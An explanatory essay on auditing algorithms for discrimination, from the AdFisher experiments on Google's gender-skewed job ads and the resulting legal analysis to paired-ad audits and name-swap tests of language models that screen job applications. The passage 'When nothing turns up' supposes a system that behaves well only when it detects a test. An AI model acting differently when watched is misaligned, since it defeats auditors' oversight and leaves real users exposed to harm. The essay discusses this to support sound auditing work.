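Opting out of tracking clearly affected the ads shown. Among agents that had visited car websites, the group that opted out saw 139 distinct ads, compared with 293 for the group that didn't.

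In the main dating experiment, all the agents visited a website that caused Google to list dating as an interest, and half of them then removed that interest. An ad headed "Are You Single?" appeared 2,433 times to the agents that kept the interest and 78 times to those that removed it. A repeat in July with different dating websites was inconclusive.

To test ad choice, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with 100 agents and counted the ads that contained "dating", "romance" or "relationship". The group that kept the dating interest received 109 such ads, and the group that removed it received 34. The adjusted p-value was 0.0456, just below the 5% threshold. Two experiments on weight loss found effects in opposite directions, and neither was significant, so the evidence that removing an interest reduces related ads comes only from the dating experiment.

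### Google News and privacy tools

The same approach works on systems other than advertising. In *Information Flow Experiments to detect News Personalization*, Datta, Datta and colleagues ran 13 experiments on Google News and found an effect in two. Editing the site's personalisation settings changed the articles, as did combining news reading with searches. Visiting other websites, editing ad interests, signing in, and reading only one agency or category of news made no detectable difference, even though most of these experiments collected more than 100,000 articles each. The researchers concluded that the site personalised news in ways a reader would expect, but they found no filter bubble, in which a site narrows what people see without their noticing. The 11 null results make a large, consistent effect unlikely but don't rule out a subtle one.

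To test privacy tools, Datta and colleagues compared four groups of agents, which either visited car websites or didn't, with or without a tool installed. In the AdBlockPlus experiment, the visits significantly changed the ads without the tool (p = 0.022) but not with it (p = 0.062). The researchers labelled AdBlockPlus "completely effective", which is generous because 0.062 is close to the threshold and they themselves suspected that a larger sample would reveal some remaining influence. They also found that installing AdBlockPlus changed the ads shown to agents that had visited car sites (p = 0.004), but an ad blocker can change which ads appear without stopping any tracking. The Ghostery experiment was inconclusive because the car sites had no significant effect even without the tool (p = 0.064), so there was no established effect for it to prevent.

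### Who caused the skew in the job ads?

The gender experiment varied only the agents' gender setting. Its results don't show how often real women saw the "$200k+" ads, because real men and women also browse differently, which could widen or narrow the gap. But all the agents followed the same script, so the male agents can't have received more of the ads by browsing in ways that made them look older, richer or more experienced. If Google's system did treat them as richer, it must have inferred this from the gender setting, using patterns it had found among real users.

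The researchers told some people at Google about their findings in late 2014 but received no official response. MIT Technology Review reports that in June 2015 they noticed a new disclaimer on Ad Settings that the listed interests controlled only "some of the Google ads that you see". Google's spokeswoman Andrea Faville told the magazine that advertisers could choose their audience within Google's policies, and that the company was looking at the study's methodology. Google also suggested to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that women may have seen a greater variety of ads because advertisers generally target women more, according to the researchers' project page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*.

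Tschantz and the two Dattas returned to the question with Jael Makagon and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. In *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018), they explain how each party could have produced the skew.

The Barrett Group could have asked Google to show its ads to men. In late 2017 the researchers posed as advertisers and found that Google allowed this. Garg's lecture slides, *Discrimination in Platforms*, reproduce the results. Google showed one test ad 56,497 times, only to women, and another 73,607 times, only to men. The researchers also targeted a housing ad by interests that served as proxies for gender. In about a day it appeared more than 23,000 times, 75% of them to men. These tests don't show whether the Barrett Group targeted its ads by gender. The company denied doing so and said it looked for people over 45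 with executive experience and incomes above $100,000, criteria that favour men anyway.

Google's suggestion to the Pittsburgh newspaper would make the other advertisers responsible. If they bid more for women, the ads of a company that bids the same for everyone will be shown mostly to men. The May data give little support to the claim about variety, since the female group saw 545 distinct ads and the male group 533. But women can be more expensive to reach without seeing a wider range of ads. A study on Facebook gives better evidence for this mechanism. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker placed a gender-neutral ad there for careers in science and technology, and more men than women saw it. They attribute this to the higher price of reaching women, and found that men also saw more of the ads on three other platforms.

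Google's software may also have learned the skew from users' clicks. These would have been real people's clicks, because the agents never clicked. If men click on executive job ads more often and the advertiser pays per click, Google earns more by showing the ads to men. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so clicks alone would not explain the skew there. The Barrett Group's ads may have been different. Google's staff could also have programmed the skew deliberately, or it could have come from a bug, a hacker or several causes at once.

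Outsiders cannot settle this, because all of these causes would lie inside the same composite system. In the original study, Datta and colleagues say they would blame both Google and the advertiser if Google had made it easy for the advertiser to discriminate, only the advertiser if it had got around Google's safeguards, and only Google if Google had chosen men by itself. They point out that Google and the advertiser each have enough information to audit the other. Anupam Datta was by then working with Microsoft on a version of AdFisher for use inside the company.

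They are equally careful about the word "discrimination". They argue that no scientific study can show that discrimination is unjust, because science can't establish what ought to be the case. Their personal opinion is that this instance was unjust, since encouraging more men than women to seek highly paid work could widen the pay gap. They would think so even if an algorithm had simply learned that men were more likely to click. A reader can accept the experiment but reject this judgement, or think that a few coaching ads have too small an effect to matter.

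### Would the law hold anyone liable?

The 2018 paper analyses US law as it stood in February of that year. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids job ads that indicate a preference based on sex, and intent is irrelevant. But the ban covers only employers, employment agencies, labor organizations and joint labor-management committees. The Barrett Group coaches people and does not appear to find them jobs, and Google is probably not an employment agency either. Datta and colleagues therefore conclude that the findings do not appear to show any violation of the law. (Some states also prohibit helping others to discriminate, which could reach Google if a covered employer used its services to target by gender.)

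The Fair Housing Act contains a similar ban that applies to everyone, so the authors ask what would happen if a housing ad had shown the same skew. Google would probably defend itself under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others create. A service loses this protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Courts had protected Craigslist when its users posted discriminatory housing ads, but not Roommates.com, which required users to answer questions about sex and sexual orientation and built profiles from the answers. The authors apply this distinction to four possible causes of the skew.

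| Cause of the skew | Would Section 230 protect Google, in the authors' view? |
|---|---|
| The advertiser selected a gender | Probably, because Google only provided a neutral tool |
| The advertiser selected keywords linked to gender | Often, but it depends on how Google used them |
| Google's software learned to select by gender | No, because Google did the targeting |
| Other advertisers bid more for women | No, because Google made the final decision about who saw the ad |

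The bidding case seems the most open to dispute. Google might apply the same rule to every bid without considering gender, and a court could reasonably attribute the result to the bidders.

All four cases also share a difficulty. The legal test is whether an ordinary reader would take an ad to express a preference, but someone who receives a neutrally worded ad cannot see who didn't receive it. The authors reply that newspapers once sorted neutral job ads into columns for men and women, and that the Supreme Court upheld a ban on this in 1973. Housing regulations also treat it as discriminatory to choose advertising outlets that keep information from a protected group. They argue that it would be odd if advertisers could escape the ban by hiding the sorting from readers. They concede that parts of their argument may apply too broadly, since a user might suspect gender targeting even in an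 ad that everyone received.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development later brought a case of this kind against Facebook. According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), the department alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithms excluded people from seeing housing ads even when the advertiser had not asked for it.

In October 2020, Google adopted a policy, quoted by Garg, that barred advertisers from targeting housing, employment and credit ads by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. A few months later, The Markup's *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People from Seeing Job Ads* (2021) reported that employers and landlords had still been able to exclude people whose gender Google listed as "unknown". The policy restricted only how advertisers chose their audience, so even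 if it were fully enforced, an ad open to everyone could still go mostly to men if women cost more to reach or if the software predicted that men were more likely to click.

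## How far does the method carry over to audits of machine-learning models?

Later audits of ad delivery drew more on the findings about job ads than on the proofs behind them. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, cite the AdFisher study and the 2018 legal analysis, and describe their work as exploring such findings in depth. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, list the same two papers among the work they build on, but don't cite the methodology paper. Both groups change one input, keep the rest the same and compare the outputs, as in an information flow experiment, but they analyse the results with z-tests rather than permutation tests.

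Imana and colleagues also point out that the AdFisher study could not separate the platform's part in the skew from the effects of user activity and competition among advertisers. To address this, they ran ads themselves, as Ali and colleagues had done before them.

### Audits that buy their own ads

An advertiser chooses an ad's content, audience and budget, and gets a report on who saw it. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. They first tested Lambrecht and Tucker's suggestion that women cost more to reach, by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, so the market alone can skew who sees an ad.

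They then kept the budget and audience the same and changed the content. Ads about bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 80% men, and ads about cosmetics reached audiences that were over 90% women. Users could still have caused this difference, because Facebook learns from their clicks. So the researchers made some images more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but Facebook's software could still read the picture. Delivery differed significantly depending on which picture was hidden. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, and rival advertisers had no reason to bid differently. The remaining explanation is Facebook's own automated estimate of who would find the ad relevant.

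Real job ads also reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an 85% female audience, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached a 75% Black audience. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, then inferred race from the location Facebook reported.

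A platform might answer that it was only matching jobs to qualified people, which US law allows. Imana and colleagues tested this by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces. Domino's drivers are 98% male, for example, while more than half of Instacart's are women. The researchers ran both ads at once, to the same audience, and compared the share of women among the people who saw each. They did the same for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller, with three audiences for each pair. On Facebook all nine comparisons were significant. On LinkedIn only one was. (The paper describes that exception as both the opposite of what the researchers expected and a case of more women seeing the jeweller's ad, which is what they did expect. One of the two must be a slip.)

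These experiments reverse the one about Google's gender setting, because they change the ad and look at the gender of the users who are shown it. A positive result shows that the ad's content affects the platform's choice of audience in a way that correlates with gender. It does not show that the platform uses gender as an input, since the software may be using the pages people like or the places they shop.

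Tschantz and colleagues' objection to treating individual ads as independent also applies to the statistics. The z-test treats each showing of an ad as a separate observation, but the experimenters assign content to whole ads. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes independence, which only the platform could verify. Their main result probably holds even if each pair of ads counts as a single observation. All six Facebook comparisons for drivers and engineers went in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance one time in 64. An outsider cannot do much better with one campaign, because auditors see only aggregated reports of who received an ad, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

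Paired ads have since become the standard design. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) calls them the state of the art and reports that the work of Ali and colleagues was a starting point for a US Justice Department lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta later introduced a system meant to keep the gender and racial mix of the audience for housing, employment and credit ads close to that of its ads in general. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) presents the first black-box audit of how this system affects the delivery and cost of real ads, using a method inspired by the earlier paired-ad studies. *Into the Unknown* (2026) measures skew in a real campaign for small-business owners and also reduces it by splitting the budget between groups, including people whose demographics the platform doesn't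 know.

### A name in a job application

With a language model, an auditor can run a more direct version of the original experiment by changing something about a person and looking at the result. The template comes from studies of human recruiters. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, describes one in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job ads with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An auditor can give the same kind of résumés to a language model and have it score them.

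Resetting a machine-learning model is much easier than resetting Google was. A model that handles each request separately begins every session with the same weights and an empty conversation, so one session does not affect the next. Some hiring software is easier still because it can be rerun on the same data, which was not possible with Google's ad auctions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied models from a company called pymetrics that always give the same score for the same data. The researchers sampled 1,000 past applicants, had the company run their data through 495 models, and obtained results for 939 of the applicants.

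Even with fresh sessions, a chatbot may carry memories from one conversation to another, the provider may replace the model during the audit, and most language models choose their words partly at random. Randomising the order of the sessions protects against a change of model, just as it protected the ad experiments against changes during the day.

Suppose an auditor has ten résumés and sends each one in two fresh sessions, once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding one, tossing a coin to decide which goes first. Nine résumés score one point higher with the white-sounding name, and one scores a point lower. If the name has no effect, all 1,024 ways of swapping the names within pairs are equally likely. Only 11 of them give a difference at least this large in favour of the white-sounding names, so the p-value is about 0.011.

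The auditor still has to choose the experimental unit carefully. Sending one résumé a thousand times gives a precise answer about that résumé but no evidence about applicants in general. If the model replies with written assessments, the auditor also has to remove the names from them before analysis. AdFisher's approach would be to train a classifier to guess the name from the reply, and if the reply begins "Emily is a strong candidate", the classifier will be right every time. That counts as interference under the definition, but it shows only that the model repeated the name.

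| | Hidden images on Facebook | Paired job ads | Names on résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ali and colleagues | Imana and colleagues | Invented example |
| Unit | An ad | An ad | A fresh session |
| Treatment | The nearly invisible picture | The employer | The name |
| Output | Gender of the people reached | Gender of the people reached | The model's score |
| Null hypothesis | The picture does not affect who sees the ad | The employer does not affect the share of women | The name does not affect the scores |
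| Can the auditor reset the system? | No | No | Nearly, if sessions share no memory |

### When nothing turns up

The LinkedIn audit found little evidence of skew, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. In the figures Imana and colleagues published for one audience, women made up 49% of recipients whose gender could be inferred for the Domino's ad and 54% for the Instacart ad, a difference in the predicted direction. But they could infer gender for only about 900 impressions across the two ads, and in a sample that small, a difference must reach about six and a half percentage points to be significant.

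An auditor of a language model can run far more sessions, so noise is less of a problem. Untried inputs are still a problem, as the theorem about noninterference implies. If a model uses the applicant's name only to decide between borderline candidates, an auditor who sends ten excellent résumés and ten hopeless ones will find nothing, however many times they repeat the test. Tschantz and colleagues write that showing noninterference scientifically would require a theory of how the system works and then a proof within that theory, but nobody has such a theory for a large neural network.

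The system may also treat testers differently from ordinary users. Tschantz and his co-authors reply that a flow found under such conditions still exists, although it may not be typical. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses a positive result, but it doesn't help if a system behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. The experiment then finds nothing while ordinary users are still affected. Buying ads avoids part of this problem because real users receive them. In a language-model audit, a thousand copies of one résumé with different names would be easy to recognise as a test, so varied, realistic applications are safer.

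### Effects that are real but small

With enough sessions, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a model recommends 50.5% of applicants with one set of names and 50% with another, 100,000 sessions per group will give a p-value of about 0.025. The name has an effect, but it is too small to influence most people's choice of employer.

One way to handle this is to limit the effect instead of requiring it to be zero. Differential privacy does this for personal data by requiring that changing one person's record multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the designer picks. Noninterference is the special case where $\varepsilon$ is zero. With Shayak Sen and Anupam Datta, Tschantz showed that this requirement limits a causal effect and holds whether or not people's records are related. If two sisters have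 the same genetic condition, one sister's record also reveals information about the other. But changing one record in the database doesn't change the other, and the guarantee covers only the effect of that change.

US employment regulators use a rougher limit, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a hiring process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. The invented model above would pass because the ratio of its selection rates is 99%.

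But an average can hide large effects. Bommasani and colleagues examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions that pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When they looked separately at each of the 772 positions with enough data, 17.6% showed an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 10.6% still did after a correction for the number of tests. That 10.6% of positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

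Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives an example in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A model might select too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, yet look balanced on average. An audit that sends résumés to a language model could miss this pattern if it pooled every occupation into one test. (The article gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to the affected positions, but in the study 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.)

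### Features that stand in for race

The pymetrics study is observational rather than an information flow experiment, because nobody assigned applicants a race at random. An experiment on race would have missed the problem, because the models never received anyone's race or name. They scored people on how they played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. An auditor who changed the race in an applicant's file and ran the model again would have found no effect, however many applicants the audit included.

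Tschantz took up this difficulty in a later paper, *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), which surveys what people mean when they say a model uses one feature, such as a zip code, as a proxy for another, such as race. Some definitions are statistical. A feature has the capacity to be a proxy if it can predict race, and the outcome shows an impact if the model's decisions are also associated with race. Other definitions are causal and depend on whether the feature changes the model's decisions, which Tschantz calls proxy use. Still others depend on intention, such as whether someone chose the feature to exclude a group.

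Information flow experiments bear on proxy use, but even that has more than one meaning. Let $P$ be the suspected proxy, $\vec X'$ the model's other inputs and $\hat Y$ its decision. The proxy has influence if, for some fixed values of the other inputs, changing $P$ changes the probability of some decision:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=\hat y\mid \mathrm{do}(P=p,\vec X'=\vec x')]\neq\Pr[\hat Y=\hat y\mid \mathrm{do}(P=p',\vec X'=\vec x')].$$

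The "do" marks an intervention. Tschantz notes that this notion is related to probabilistic interference. A total effect drops the condition on the other inputs and lets them respond:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=\hat y\mid \mathrm{do}(P=p)]\neq\Pr[\hat Y=\hat y\mid \mathrm{do}(P=p')].$$

A feature's influence on a model can differ from its total effect. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, imagine a model that ranks software engineers almost entirely by years of programming experience. Changing only the university subject on an application barely affects the score. But people who study computing start programming earlier, so the choice of subject has a large total effect through experience. A feature can also have influence but no total effect. Suppose a model adds two features, and the first causes the second to equal minus its own value. Any change to the first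 feature then causes an opposite change in the second, so the sum stays the same.

The experiment can detect only those of these indirect routes that fall inside the boundary the experimenter draws around the black box. In the Google experiments, anything the system inferred from the male setting was inside the box, so the test could detect its effect on the ads. The agents' scripted browsing was outside the box, so if Google showed executive jobs to people who read about golf, and more men than women read about golf, the experiment would have missed that route.

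An auditor can test whether a model uses a proxy for a protected attribute by changing the suspected proxy instead of the attribute. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year, and 30% of female applicants have had one but only 10% of male applicants. Swapping male and female names on the résumés would not change the model's decisions. The auditor needs both an experiment that adds and removes the career break, to show that the model uses it, and data on applicants, to show that such breaks are three times as common among the women.

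Tschantz also sketches an experiment to test whether a proxy causes the gap between groups. Each experimental unit is a whole set of applicants. The auditor removes the proxy from a randomly chosen half of the sets, runs the model on all of them, and checks whether its decisions correlate less with race where the proxy is missing. The answer may depend on how the auditor removes the proxy, since deleting its values can give a different result from replacing them with the average.

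Such experiments cannot determine whether a feature should be called a proxy. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia will use it. Tschantz nevertheless finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, because it is much more closely connected to the disease. Many learning algorithms use every available feature at least slightly, so he suggests that auditors may need to prioritize the largest effects. Tschantz concludes that no single definition of "proxy" is right, and that a strict ban on proxies would rule out almost all classification.

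Weerts and colleagues turn Tschantz's distinction between capacity and use into a proposed test for direct discrimination, which usually can't be justified under EU law. The test requires that the model use a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex, and that it apply the criterion to someone's disadvantage. An experiment could help prove that the model uses the criterion. They warn that a model that doesn't meet these conditions may still discriminate unlawfully in other ways.

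### Can anyone change only race?

A more basic objection to changing a protected attribute while holding everything else constant is that race may not be something that can vary alone. *Testing discrimination in practice* illustrates this with a study in which Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers wore similar clothes, drove similar rental cars and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Yet if dealers discriminate partly by dress and manner, these controls removed some of the discrimination the study was meant to detect. The researchers did not standardize the testers' accents, so they in effect treated accent, but not clothing, as part of race.

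Names have the same problem. A name may suggest social class as well as race, or be unfamiliar, and a language model could respond to any of these.

One reply is that such studies give a lower bound on discrimination, since they leave out any that is based on what the researchers held constant. That is plausible for the car dealers but less so for names, where part of the measured effect may be about class. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann offers another defence, that audits matter because they provoke a strong and valid moral intuition. Most people don't need a theory of race to object when two identical résumés get different answers.

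The best reply is for the auditor to vary what the decision-maker sees instead of trying to vary race. The textbook chapter gives the example of a journal editor who randomly sends some papers to reviewers with the authors' names and others without them. The authors are real people, so nobody has to invent a version of them with a different gender, and the editor uses gender only to group the results afterwards.

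The same design would work for a language model that screens job applications. The auditor takes real applications, removes the names from a random half, and compares the gap between groups in the two halves. If the gap is smaller without the names, showing the names widens it, whatever they may signal. To test the effect of other details, such as a career break or a postcode, the auditor would have to hide them in a separate experiment.
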